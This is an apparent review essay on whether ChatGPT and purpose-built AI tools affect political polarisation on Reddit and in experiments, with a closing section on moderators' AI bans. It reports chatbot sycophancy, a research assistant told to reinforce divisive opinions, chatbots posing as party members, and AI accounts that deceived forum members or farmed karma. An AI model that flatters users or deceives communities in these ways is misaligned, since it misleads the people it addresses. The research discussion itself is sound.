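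The researchers scored each comment's political slant by counting phrases that one party used much more than the other in 2021 congressional speeches. Democratic phrases include "gun violence" and "voting rights act", and Republican phrases include "illegal immigrants" and "national debt". Liberal phrases pull a comment's score towards −1, conservative phrases pull it towards 1, and a comment with neither scores 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores from June to December 2021 and called the person liberal-leaning if the average was below 0 and conservative-leaning if it was above. They also gave each comment a toxicity score from about 0 to 1 and a hostility score on nearly the same scale.

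The phrases in a comment show its topic more reliably than its author's political side. Someone who writes that voter ID laws are racist, for example, uses a Republican phrase and may score as a conservative. The paper reprints a comment in which a member pasted in ChatGPT's advice on how House Republicans could elect a Speaker. Although the comment only discusses tactics, it scores 0.053 on the conservative side, higher than at least three-quarters of all comments. The researchers also compared their scores with seven machine-learning classifiers of political leaning. All seven correlated positively with the phrase scores, but none explained more than about 0.1% of the variation in them, partly because at least half the comments contain no listed phrase and score exactly 0.

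By this method, half the comments came from conservative-leaning people and less than a third from liberal-leaning people, which is odd for r/politics. *No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021) examined the forum during the 2016 presidential election, identifying supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by whether they posted in the candidates' own subreddits. Clinton supporters' comments on r/politics received much higher vote scores on average, and the researchers concluded that opinion there leaned liberal. The forum may have changed by 2021, but it is more likely that many of the "conservatives" were liberals discussing Republican topics.

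### Small shifts and large percentiles

The table gives the estimated effect of ChatGPT's release on the average comment, along with the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual comments vary.

| Measure | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant (−1 liberal, 1 conservative) | −0.0030 | +0.0026 | 0.035 |
| Hostility (about 0 to 1) | −0.0039 | −0.0043 | 0.121 |
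| Toxicity (0 to 1) | −0.0022 | −0.0017 | 0.325 |

After ChatGPT's release, both political camps moved further from the centre in slant, by about a twelfth of a standard deviation. Hostility fell by about a thirtieth of a standard deviation and toxicity by less than a hundredth, though the changes in toxicity are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Wang and colleagues describe the shifts as much larger. They write that a shift of 0.003 would put the median liberal or conservative comment in the most extreme 30% of its camp, and that the fall in toxicity would put the median comment at about the 20th percentile. Such small changes can move a comment that far because so many comments have almost the same score. If 70 comments out of 100 score exactly 0, a comment that moves from 0 to 0.001 overtakes all the others at 0. Toxicity scores bunch in the same way. The median toxicity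 score is 0.003 and a quarter of comments score 0.001 or less, so a drop of 0.002 takes the median comment below many others that nobody would find rude. The average toxicity score would have fallen from 0.173 to about 0.171.

An average shift of 0.003 is more like three extra comments in every hundred containing enough partisan phrases to score 0.1. The typical comment did not move by 0.003, because a comment without any listed phrase stays at 0.

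### How views and tone could part

Ideological and affective polarisation can move in opposite directions. People with opposite views on abortion can discuss them courteously, while those who agree on most policies can loathe each other's parties.

Using AI to reword comments could produce this split even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a member writes, "Only an idiot would vote for these crooks." The comment is hostile but contains no phrase from either list, so its slant is 0. An LLM then turns it into a calm paragraph about gun violence and the Voting Rights Act. Hostility falls, and the slant score moves towards the liberal end.

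Wang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, sycophancy. When a member asks ChatGPT to write a reply to a post, the reply tends to agree with the post. A reply to an ally therefore puts their shared position more strongly than the member would have, while a reply to an opponent concedes something and is milder than the member's usual comments. The researchers say that replies to allies have the larger effect overall, so the camps move further apart. Hostility falls in both cases because the LLM's replies are polite to everyone.

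The study compared replies with their writers' average slant in the three months before ChatGPT's release. Replies that a detector classed as LLM-assisted moved further towards the slant of the post they answered than replies classed as human did. This held for liberals and conservatives, and for posts from either side.

Sycophancy does not clearly predict this pattern, because an LLM could agree with the member using it rather than the post they are answering. A member who asks ChatGPT to explain why a post is wrong will usually get a rebuttal. LLM-assisted replies to opponents would soften only if members gave vague instructions or the model did not follow those instructions.

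### The camps moved in the wrong year

The estimate for slant compares the change after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the change after the same date in 2021. In the researchers' regression, liberal-leaning authors' comments moved 0.0029 towards neutral after the 2021 date and 0.0001 away from it after the 2022 date. The difference, 0.0030, is the reported effect. Conservative-leaning authors' comments moved towards neutral both times, by 0.0029 and then 0.0003. Neither group became noticeably more partisan after ChatGPT's release, but neither repeated the previous winter's move towards the centre.

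That earlier move probably comes from the sorting. Imagine 1,000 members who each write one comment a season. In any season, one comment in ten happens to mention gun violence and scores −0.1, and the rest score 0. A researcher looks at autumn 2021 and calls the 100 members who mentioned it liberal-leaning. Their average that autumn is −0.1. In winter, only ten of them mention it again, so the average is −0.01 and the group appears to have moved 0.09 towards neutral. The next autumn and winter, the average is −0.01 both times. Difference-in-differences then gives

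0 − 0.09 = −0.09,

and the liberals seem to have become more liberal after November 2022, though no member has changed at all.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019) warn in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* that it can bias difference-in-differences when researchers choose groups by their outcomes in the "before" period. They recommend using outcomes from an earlier period instead. Wang and colleagues sorted people by their comments from 1 June to 1 December 2021, which includes the whole "before" period of their control year.

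The researchers' own checks can be used to test this explanation. They repeated the analysis with the date moved back by six months and by a year to see whether other events could have produced the result. The table gives the regression results for these tests and the main analysis, showing how far each camp moved after five different dates. A positive number means that a camp's comments moved away from neutral.

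| Date | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Sorting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | +0.0003 | −0.0001 | not yet begun |
| 30 May 2021 | +0.0033 | +0.0018 | begins two days later |
| 30 November 2021 | −0.0029 | −0.0029 | ends a day later |
| 30 May 2022 | −0.0003 | −0.0002 | over |
| 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT) | +0.0001 | −0.0003 | over |

The camps moved apart when the sorting period began and came back together when it ended. At the other three dates, including ChatGPT's release, they barely moved. If ChatGPT had caused the camps to move apart, the shift should appear in the last row.

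Wang and colleagues interpret the same tests as support for their result. With the date moved back a year, the estimated effect was about as large as the main estimate but in the opposite direction, so they conclude that no earlier trend towards polarisation could explain their result. That is a fair reply to the worry that Reddit was already polarising. But a test on a date when nothing relevant happened should give an estimate near zero, and one as large as the main estimate suggests a fault in the comparison.

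They also ran a test with the date moved to the midterm elections of 8 November 2022, using only data from before ChatGPT's release. Neither camp's slant moved by more than 0.001, so the election itself is unlikely to have driven people apart. But the test could not have detected the sorting problem, because in the control year both sides of that date fall inside the sorting period.

Other results in the paper also fit regression to the mean. The estimated shift was about four times larger for less active people, who wrote 20 comments or fewer during the sorting period, than for active ones. It was about 20 times larger for the most partisan third of each camp than for the most centrist third. The researchers suggest that less active people relied more on ChatGPT. But an average of three or four comments is also a poor guide to what someone will write next, and people with extreme averages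 tend to move back toward the mean the most.

The signs of AI use have the same weakness. Relative to the control year, less active people's comments became about three words longer, and the detector rated them as less human. But for liberals in this group, comments got 3.2 words shorter after November 2021 and only 0.2 words shorter after November 2022. People the researchers sorted into a camp based on one comment had probably written a long one, since longer comments are more likely to contain a listed phrase. After ChatGPT's release, the detector rated this group's comments as slightly more human than before.

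Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the August 2026 revision of their paper, first released in January, that they found a deviation from the previous year's pattern, not an absolute divergence. They also say that they cannot tell from comments whether anyone's beliefs changed. They could remove the sorting problem by classifying people from their comments in, say, spring 2021 and rerunning the analysis.

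### Which replies did AI help to write?

The main estimates use every comment, so they do not depend on detecting AI, but the evidence for sycophancy does. Wang and colleagues label as LLM-assisted the 30% of comments that an OpenAI detector scored as least human. La Cava and colleagues' strict estimate for r/politics peaked at 1.28% in September 2023, six months after Wang and colleagues' data end. The true share was probably higher than 1.28%, but 30% in the first three months after ChatGPT's release is hard to believe.

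The detector does badly on this forum. The median comment is 21 words long, which gives any detector little text to analyse. On average, it gave comments in the sample a 29% probability of being human-written, even though people wrote roughly three-quarters of them before ChatGPT came out.

The detector flagged 30% of comments. If AI wrote 1.28% of comments and the detector caught all of them, about 96% of the flagged comments would still be human-written. How this affects the comparison of replies depends on why the detector flagged those human comments.

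If the detector flagged human comments at random, the flagged group would be mostly human comments, and the measured difference between AI and human replies would be about a twenty-third of its true size. Such errors would hide an effect rather than create one, which would make the researchers' finding more impressive.

Systematic errors in labelling comments as LLM-assisted can create an apparent effect where none exists. The researchers report that the comments they label this way are longer, contain more passive verbs and are more predictable, but people have always written some comments like that. A long reply to a post about the Voting Rights Act is likely to name the act whether or not it agrees with the post, so it scores as leaning the same way as the post, while a short "lol, sure" scores 0. Stock political phrases are also predictable, so the detector may pick out the very comments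 that contain the phrases used to calculate the slant score.

Wang and colleagues got similar results with other cut-offs, such as 10% and 50%. When looking for signs of AI use, they also treated the detector's score as a continuous measure and checked it against comment length and predictability. These checks address the objection that the 30% cut-off is arbitrary. They do not fix systematic errors, because long and formal human comments score as less human at any cut-off. A better check would apply the same labels to replies from 2021. If the flagged replies from that year also leaned towards the posts they answered, AI could not be the reason.

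The size of the proposed effect also depends on how much AI text there was. Suppose LLMs help with a share *a* of the comments, a share *s* of those answer allies, and each LLM moves its reply a distance *d* towards the post. The average outward shift is then

*a*(2*s* − 1)*d*,

because replies to allies push outwards and replies to opponents pull back. Take *s* as 0.8. To produce a shift of 0.003 when *a* is 30%, *d* has to be 0.017, or half a standard deviation. When *a* is 1.28%, it has to be 0.39, about 11 standard deviations, and no polite reply to a Reddit post is that partisan.

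If *s* is one half, the two effects cancel and the camps do not move apart. In the 2016 data, De Francisci Morales and colleagues found that Clinton supporters sent 72% of their replies on r/politics to Trump supporters, who sent 38% of theirs to Clinton supporters. Since Clinton supporters wrote 35% of the replies, about half of all replies crossed between the camps, more than chance would produce. *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces* (2019) also reports that the two camps talked to each other on r/politics and r/news, but describes such exchanges as far from the norm. Both studies cover people who had openly backed a candidate, so their findings may not hold for the forum's ordinary members in 2022. Still, these findings make it unsafe to assume that people mostly reply to allies.

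### Why comments became less hostile

Hostility fell by 0.0041 to 0.0045 after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but changed by only 0.0002 in each camp after November 2021. The fall in hostility therefore passes this comparison with the year before, which the slant result fails. Sorting people into camps did not obviously cause the fall, because the researchers sorted them by their political phrases, not by their rudeness.

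AI-written comments cannot directly account for much of the fall in hostility. If they made up 1.28% of comments, each would have to score about 0.31 lower on hostility than the comment it replaced to produce the fall. The middle half of all comments scored between 0.44 and 0.59, so even an exceptionally gentle comment would be unlikely to score that much lower. Hostility also fell among comments that the detector classed as human, and it fell most among active members, who showed the fewest signs of using ChatGPT.

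Wang and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted comments made the forum calmer and that human members adapted their language to match. This is possible, since people do adjust to the tone around them. But a few polite comments would have had to change the habits of hundreds of thousands of people within three months. The fall also appeared in nearly every group, as would also be expected if something else had calmed the whole forum.

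The midterm elections are the obvious alternative explanation. The campaign took place in autumn 2022 and was over by winter, while the control year had no midterms. The researchers ran their shifted-date tests on slant but report none for hostility or toxicity. They accept that news can affect their measures, since they attribute a brief conservative shift in December 2022 to the congressional committee that referred Donald Trump for prosecution.

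Surveys from Brazil support the idea that political hostility rises around elections and falls afterwards. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* found that hostility between supporters of Lula and Bolsonaro eased after the 2022 elections, perhaps because people's political identities mattered less to them once voting was over. Feelings may be steadier in the United States, where affective polarisation varied by only a point or two from month to month in the surveys behind *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of antidemocratic attitudes. But people can write fewer insults after an election without liking the other side any better.

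One earlier year is weak evidence of what a normal winter looks like. The margins of error are small because the estimates draw on millions of comments, but those comments cover only one earlier winter. Ibrahim and Zaki had the same problem with the number of posts on Reddit, where the estimates from their false starts varied more than the margin of error implied. For hostility, the most useful comparison would be the winter after the 2018 midterms. If comments became 0.004 less hostile then as well, ChatGPT would not be needed to explain the later drop.

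The fall in hostility may not mean that affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party, also fell. People can show this dislike by being ruder to opponents than to allies. In the 2016 data, for example, Clinton supporters wrote more negatively to Trump supporters than to each other. In Wang and colleagues' data, conservatives' hostility fell by 0.0058 when they answered other conservatives and by 0.0055 when they answered liberals, so the gap between how they treated the two sides stayed about the same. Anger in the comments did not fall consistently either. The forum seems to have become a little more civil in general, but we cannot tell from the comments whether its members felt any warmer towards the other party.

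### What early 2023 says about the present

Even a sound estimate for these three months would be a weak guide to r/politics in late 2026. Few members can have used ChatGPT regularly so soon after its release, and Wang and colleagues note that its first users may have been unusually prone to polarisation or just keen on technology. The sample also leaves out everyone who joined the forum after 2021, including any accounts created later to post AI text.

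The models have changed too, and a member can now give an assistant a long record of their own opinions. Wang and colleagues describe a chatbot that echoes the post it is answering. An assistant with that record may echo its user instead, which would make its replies to opponents firmer, the opposite of what the study describes. The study's design cannot test this today because it needs a recent year in which nobody had a chatbot. Researchers would have to assign AI help at random, or ask members about their views and feelings as well as score their comments.

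## Can AI tools built to ease disagreement reduce polarisation?

Comments on r/politics became less hostile, but whatever the cause, ChatGPT was not designed to calm political arguments. Researchers have built other AI tools for that purpose. In experiments, these tools have made arguments between opponents friendlier, brought small groups closer to agreement and encouraged people to stay in groups with mixed views. Most of the gains are small, and when researchers checked again weeks later, little was left of them.

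### Helping opponents talk, and helping them agree

For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, to chat online about gun laws with someone who disagreed with them. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. It offered three rewrites of that person's first message of more than four words, and did so again at every other turn after that, however polite or rude the message was. One rewrite restated the partner's point to show that the sender had understood it, one acknowledged that the partner was entitled to a different view, and one was more polite. The sender could pick or edit a rewrite or send the original. People accepted the suggestions about two-thirds of the time.

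The partners, who had no assistant, benefited most. On questions such as whether they felt heard, they rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in pairs without AI. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, a willingness to respect opponents and let them make their case. The assistant did not change participants' views on gun laws, as Argyle and colleagues had hoped, since they wanted a tool that improves political conversation without steering opinion.

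Partners of people who received all four planned suggestions scored about 6 points higher on reciprocity than people in equally long conversations without AI. But only 44% of participants were in conversations that lasted that long, and the comparison is fair only if the suggestions did not affect who stayed. A follow-up with participants nearly three months later found no lasting effect.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to help groups reach a shared position. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Small groups of people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to each other directly. Each member first wrote a private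 paragraph giving an opinion. One LLM drafted many possible group statements from these paragraphs, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election among the drafts, counting every member's predicted ranking equally. Members ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner, which the system used to revise it.

In one experiment, one person in each group received some training and wrote a statement to compete with the AI's, with a bonus promised if the others preferred it. The others preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, who might have done better.

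Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups became less divided by taking the difference between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A group split three to two scores 20 points (60% − 40%), and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average rise equals about one switch for every five discussions.

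In other groups, members only read and rated each other's opinions, and the score did not change, so seeing the other side's arguments was not enough. The AI may not have been essential, because views converged similarly when a group preferred the human mediator's statement. A good written compromise may bring people's views closer regardless of who writes it.

It is also debatable whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reach their own conclusions. Tessler and colleagues respond that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair summary. Their revised statements gave minority opinions a 36% weight, although the minority averaged 29% of a group. Even so, members' own views moved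 more often towards the majority than the minority.

### When people can change rooms

Argyle et al. and Tessler et al. chose who talked to whom. Members of an online community can leave when a discussion becomes unpleasant, and Huq et al. built that choice into an experiment with 711 Americans in 80 sessions. The 6 to 15 people in each session first rated their opinions on seven topics, including immigration and gun control, from −3 to 3. They then discussed the topic on which their opinions were most evenly spread. Participants started in chat rooms of three or four and talked for four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

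In 20 sessions, nobody had AI help. In another 40, GPT-4o suggested a new message whenever someone posted in the room, and participants could send, edit or ignore it. Half of these 40 sessions had individual assistance, in which the model received only the user's own opinion and instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". The other half had relational assistance, in which the model also received the opinions of everyone else in the room, with instructions to acknowledge their points, find common ground and sound cooperative. These sessions took place in July and August 2025. In May 2026, the researchers added 20 sessions without AI suggestions, in which a line on the screen asked people to do the same things as the relational assistant.

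Huq and colleagues measured opinion segregation with a version of assortativity that uses the whole opinion scale instead of two camps. It is the correlation between the opinions of people who share a room. For example, six people with the opinions 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3 might sit in two rooms of three. Because the average opinion is 0 and the rooms are equal in size, the correlation equals the average product of opinions across the six pairs who share a room, divided by the variance of the six opinions, which is 4.67.

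| Rooms | Products | Average product | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, −2) and (2, 1, −3) | −3, −6, 2, 2, −6, −3 | −2.33 | −0.50 |
| (−3, −1, −2) and (2, 1, 3) | 3, 6, 2, 2, 6, 3 | 3.67 | 0.79 |

Between the two rows, the one person in each room who differs from the rest has moved to the other room. This sharply increases segregation, although nobody has changed their mind.

In the experiment, segregation stayed level or rose slightly without AI. With relational assistance, it fell by an average of 0.135. With individual assistance, the trend in segregation was not clearly different from that without AI, but the distance in opinion between rooms grew nearly three times as fast. The on-screen advice made messages a little more positive but had no detectable effect on segregation.

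A fall of 0.135 is modest compared with the 1.29 change from one swap in the example. Real sessions were usually larger, so a single move changed the measure less, but the result could still depend on where a few dozen people chose to go. The analysis also appears to treat the five measurements from each session as independent. Each depends heavily on the one before, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the reported *p* of 0.004 suggests.

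The comparison with the on-screen advice is weaker. Those sessions ran about nine months after the others, so they were not part of the random assignment, and they were smaller (7.7 people on average, against 9.4 with relational assistance). Their margin of error also includes a fall of about 0.10, only slightly less than the fall with the AI. Still, it is plausible that people find it hard to follow such advice in the middle of a three-minute argument about immigration, whereas the AI gave them a finished sentence.

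The experiment also does not show which part of relational assistance mattered, because the relational assistant had both more information and a friendlier instruction. The individual assistant is a harsher comparison than the general writing tools that Møller and colleagues tested, because the researchers told it not to seek compromise.

About a third of participants changed rooms after each round, with or without AI, but the rooms they moved to differed between the two groups. Rooms with many positive messages tended to be more mixed in the next round, though the statistical evidence for this link is weak. Without AI, people's messages were less positive the further their opinions were from those of others in the room. Relational assistance removed most of that decline. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated opinion at any point, so persuasion explains little of the mixing.

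### A few heavy users

About a quarter of participants with relational assistance never sent an AI suggestion, and three-quarters used suggestions for fewer than half of their messages. AI still wrote 37% of all messages in those sessions, because the people who relied on it most also posted most. People sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used without editing them.

The people who used the AI most did not end up among people with noticeably more varied views than other participants did. This is consistent with the AI changing the conversation for everyone, including those who never use it. A forum might become more welcoming even if only some of its members adopt such an assistant. By the same reasoning, a few prolific members using an assistant that sharpens their opinions could make the forum less welcoming.

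Sending suggestions unedited has drawbacks, though. One suggestion, written for a person who opposed stricter immigration rules, began, "I think prioritizing children's safety is key", so the others in the room may have heard a milder opinion than that person held. On a real forum, members might also distrust friendliness they suspected came from a machine.

### Chatbots that defy party stereotypes

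In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether polarisation falls when people encounter someone whose opinion does not match their party's. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to write their opinion on an issue of their choice and then discuss it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's party or of the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

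The researchers measured affective polarisation as people's warmth towards their own party minus their warmth towards the other party, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Before the chat, the average gap was 47.5 points. The table compares three other groups to the participants whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion.

| Chatbot's role | Affective polarisation | Satisfaction with the chat (1 to 5) | Trust in AI afterwards |
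|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

The two combinations that defied expectations, an ally who disagreed and an opponent who agreed, reduced polarisation in different ways. People who chatted with an agreeing opponent felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party, while those who chatted with a disagreeing ally mainly felt colder towards their own, by 2.3 points. Both count as reduced polarisation on this measure, though someone who hopes to heal political divisions may not see colder feelings towards one's own party as progress. Polarisation also fell after chats with a disagreeing opponent, but this effect disappeared when the researchers kept only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Participants' own positions on the issue did not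 change in any group.

Every participant used a chatbot, so the results only show how a contrary chatbot compares with a flattering one. Kim and colleagues chose that baseline because people mostly discuss politics with those who agree with them. But the flattering chatbot may itself have raised both polarisation and trust in AI. The lower trust in the table could partly reflect how much people like a machine that takes their side.

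At least four weeks later, the differences in affective polarisation had disappeared. The clearest remaining effect was that people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party on the issue.

Participants talked to the chatbot privately, so the experiment cannot show what such a bot would do in a community. Readers of a thread would see how others reacted to the bot, and some would probably pile on. A site would also have to label the bot clearly, because an AI account posing as a Republican member would repeat the deception that angered members of r/changemyview.

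A chatbot may surprise people even when it expresses typical opinions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 500 partisans spent ten minutes discussing the environment with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Beforehand, Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying green products. The Republican chatbot expressed less concern than real Republicans do, but it was closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses. After the chat, participants estimated the other side's views more accurately and felt 4.3 points warmer towards it on a 100-point scale.

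That first result is a simple before-and-after comparison. In a later experiment with Democrats only, the researchers randomly assigned some to talk to the Republican bot and others to chat with a bot about cats and dogs. The first group rated Republicans 29 out of 100, and the second rated them 17.

### When balanced summaries make other writing one-sided

An AI can also ease disagreement by giving everyone the same balanced account of a subject. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that this could push human writers towards one-sided content. The argument rests on a theoretical economic model, and the paper does not test whether writers behave this way.

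In the model, some aspects of an event matter to everybody, such as whether a new product is safe, while others matter more to readers with particular interests, such as whether the product suits a sustainable lifestyle. A fixed number of producers write about the event, each with limited space. They choose how much space to give the common facts and which particular interests to serve with the rest.

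Each reader uses one source, either a producer or the AI. Producers can charge each reader a different price, which stands in for targeted advertising, and the AI is free. The AI gives the whole truth with probability α, its reliability, and otherwise produces noise. Readers cannot tell which they received.

Let *x* be the share of space that a producer gives to common facts, *d* the angle between a reader's interests and the ones the producer serves, and γ the weight that readers put on common facts. For the readers it serves, a producer's content is worth

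λ(γ√*x* + √(1 − *x*) cos *d*),

and the AI's output is worth

λα√(2(γ² + 1)),

where λ is a constant. The common facts are worth the same to every reader, while the rest is worth less the further a reader's interests are from the producer's. The AI is equally useful to everyone. With two producers and γ = 1, the model's equations give three phases.

| AI's reliability (α) | What happens | Space for common facts |
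|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.15 | Nobody uses the AI, and producers ignore it | 71% |
| 0.15 to 0.42 | Nobody uses the AI, but producers cut some prices | 71% |
| 0.42 to 0.71 | Some readers leave for the AI | falls from 71% towards 50% |

In the middle phase, each producer cuts prices first for its best-matched readers, who had been paying the most. In the last phase, the readers whose interests are furthest from either producer's leave first. At a reliability of 0.6, about 48% of readers use the AI and the producers give 56% of their space to common facts. The producers had included many of those facts to attract the readers who left, so they now give more space to the special interests of the readers who remain.

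"Polarisation" here means only that the producers serve the same interests as before but provide less information that would also be useful to people with other interests. They do not take more extreme positions.

The effect also depends on the number of producers. With four, they give only 55% of their space to common facts even without AI, and competition from AI cannot push that share below 50%. Strong demand for facts (a higher γ) also limits the effect, because the AI must then be more reliable to attract anyone.

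The main model assumes that readers cannot use both an AI summary and the article or thread it summarises, though real readers can. It also assumes that the AI stays reliable whatever producers write. When Liu and Zhu drop the second assumption, producers have a further reason to hold back common facts, because publishing them improves the AI they compete with. This can happen even before any reader switches to the AI.

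Liu and Zhu cite figures from Piano, which collects data from hundreds of publishers' sites. Search traffic to the sites fell by 36% in 2025, while their total audience fell by only 9%. This fits the prediction that casual readers leave first, but it does not show that the articles became more one-sided.

Something similar could happen to forum members, even though they don't charge for their posts. If AI summaries draw casual readers away, the regulars may stop explaining the basics and write for each other. Nobody has yet tested this.

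### Purpose, outcome and time

Researchers studying whether AI reduces polarisation have tested tools that do quite different jobs, so their findings unsurprisingly differ. Huq and colleagues got different results from two assistants built on the same model by changing the information and instructions each received.

The user's task can matter as much as the AI's. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, had 527 Americans debate politics in writing, most of them with a chatbot. Some defended their own opinion while the chatbot argued the other side, and others had to argue against their own opinion. Defending their own opinion narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards those who agreed and disagreed with them by about a fifth of a standard deviation more than arguing against it. A cooperative chatbot worked better than a combative one only for people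 arguing against their own opinion. Overall, the chatbot debates did not narrow the gap more than writing an essay alone, but only 58 people wrote essays, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

Studies also disagree because they measure different things. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) used an LLM to vary how well political messages justified their position, how polite they were and how much willingness to compromise they showed. The best combination made high-quality replies 1.6 to 2 times as likely and left people more open to other views, but the study found no change in political attitudes. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the goal is better debate or more agreement between the two sides.

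A tool that improves one outcome can worsen another. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people who defended their own opinion against the chatbot felt somewhat less hostile afterwards than people who defended it in an essay, though chance could explain the difference. Their support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay group's, which a study that measured only feelings would have missed.

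Many of the gains fade with time. In the last experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats who had talked to a Republican bot felt 0.46 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than the cats-and-dogs group did. A week later, the difference was 0.05 and could have been due to chance. Tessler and colleagues surveyed their groups straight after the discussions, and Huq and colleagues followed theirs for four short rounds, so their results could fade just as quickly.

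*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an exception, an experiment by Walter in which a six-minute conversation with GPT-4o reduced ideological polarisation, and a weaker effect remained a month later. Walter had given the chatbot a list of arguments for more moderate views, and people may remember a good argument for longer than a pleasant conversation. But the control group talked to a chatbot that confirmed their views, so part of the lasting difference could come from that chatbot making people more extreme.

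An effect fading after a single chat is weak evidence about a community, whose members may talk every day for years. Zhu and colleagues came closer to these conditions by repeating their exercise two weeks later on a new topic. Over the two sessions, neither the participants who defended their own opinion nor those who argued against it became clearly better at seeing other people's points of view in general.

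Longer use would also depend on whether people want these tools, and they seem to prefer AI that supports their own views. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, participants sent relational suggestions less often than individual ones. Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared their party and their opinion. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, found a similar pattern: people writing fact-checking notes engaged less with AI counterarguments, even though these improved the notes most.

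Most people would also rather avoid talking to political opponents, though they mind less if the opponent is a chatbot. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked partisans to choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and some time spent thinking about their own death. On average, people found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes when the opponent was a chatbot.

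Talking to a bot from the other party may make people slightly more willing to talk to a real opponent. In another of their experiments, people chose between three minutes talking to a real opponent and three minutes thinking about death. Of those who had just talked to a bot from the other party, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% of those who had talked to a bot about cats and dogs.

If a forum offered a choice of AI assistants, the members who argue most might pick the one that strengthens their case. The forum could make the conciliatory assistant the default, but then its owner would be deciding how members sound when they disagree.

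## Do bans and checks for human users protect a community?

Many communities ban AI-written posts. On the Stack Exchange network, such bans reduced AI text, but researchers disagree about whether they increased or decreased the number of questions. Some sites also ask suspicious accounts to prove that a person runs them. This check can expose a bot, but it cannot show whether the person wrote the post.

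### What moderators want to keep out

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators, who together ran more than 100 subreddits, in the summer after ChatGPT's release. The researchers looked for communities that restricted AI, so the interviews show why some communities ban it but not how many want to.

Nine moderators complained about the quality of AI text. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where people expect long and reliable answers about history, called it "truthy-seeming" because it often included fake citations. Ten objected that AI defeats the purpose of their community, however good the text is. People join r/WritingPrompts to practise writing stories, and someone who gives the prompt to ChatGPT gets no practice. Eight feared that AI would make old kinds of abuse harder to control. On r/news, accounts had used automated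 comments to earn enough karma, Reddit's reputation points, to look established before they tried to influence how people saw a story.

As models improve, the complaints about quality should weaken, but deception will become harder to spot. The objection that a writing group is for people who write will still apply.

Formal rules about AI are still fairly rare. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) examined the same 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with a rule about AI rose from 0.6% to 1.2%, and among the largest 1% of subreddits it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. Of the 4,458 AI rules in the full 2024 collection, 55% banned AI content outright, 24% banned it with exceptions and 18% asked members to disclose it. About 57% of the rules mention images or art and only 7% mention text, so they are weak evidence of how communities treat AI-written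 discussion.

Support groups were less likely than other communities to have a rule about AI. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that communities tend to write rules after members disagree, and people in support groups may already agree about AI. The absence of a rule therefore doesn't mean that members welcome AI posts. Some communities have instead restricted posts about AI, as the subreddit r/programming did when it temporarily banned posts about LLMs.

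### What enforcement costs

Members can produce AI text much faster than moderators can check it. If one careless member generates a 600-word answer every 20 seconds, and a moderator needs four minutes to read each answer and look up two citations, that member could keep 12 moderators busy.

Most of the moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed looked for wording typical of AI, and six checked whether a post matched the user's earlier writing. Six pasted posts into AI detectors, though they knew these were unreliable. Most were confident in their own judgement, even though people in experiments have identified AI text little better than chance.

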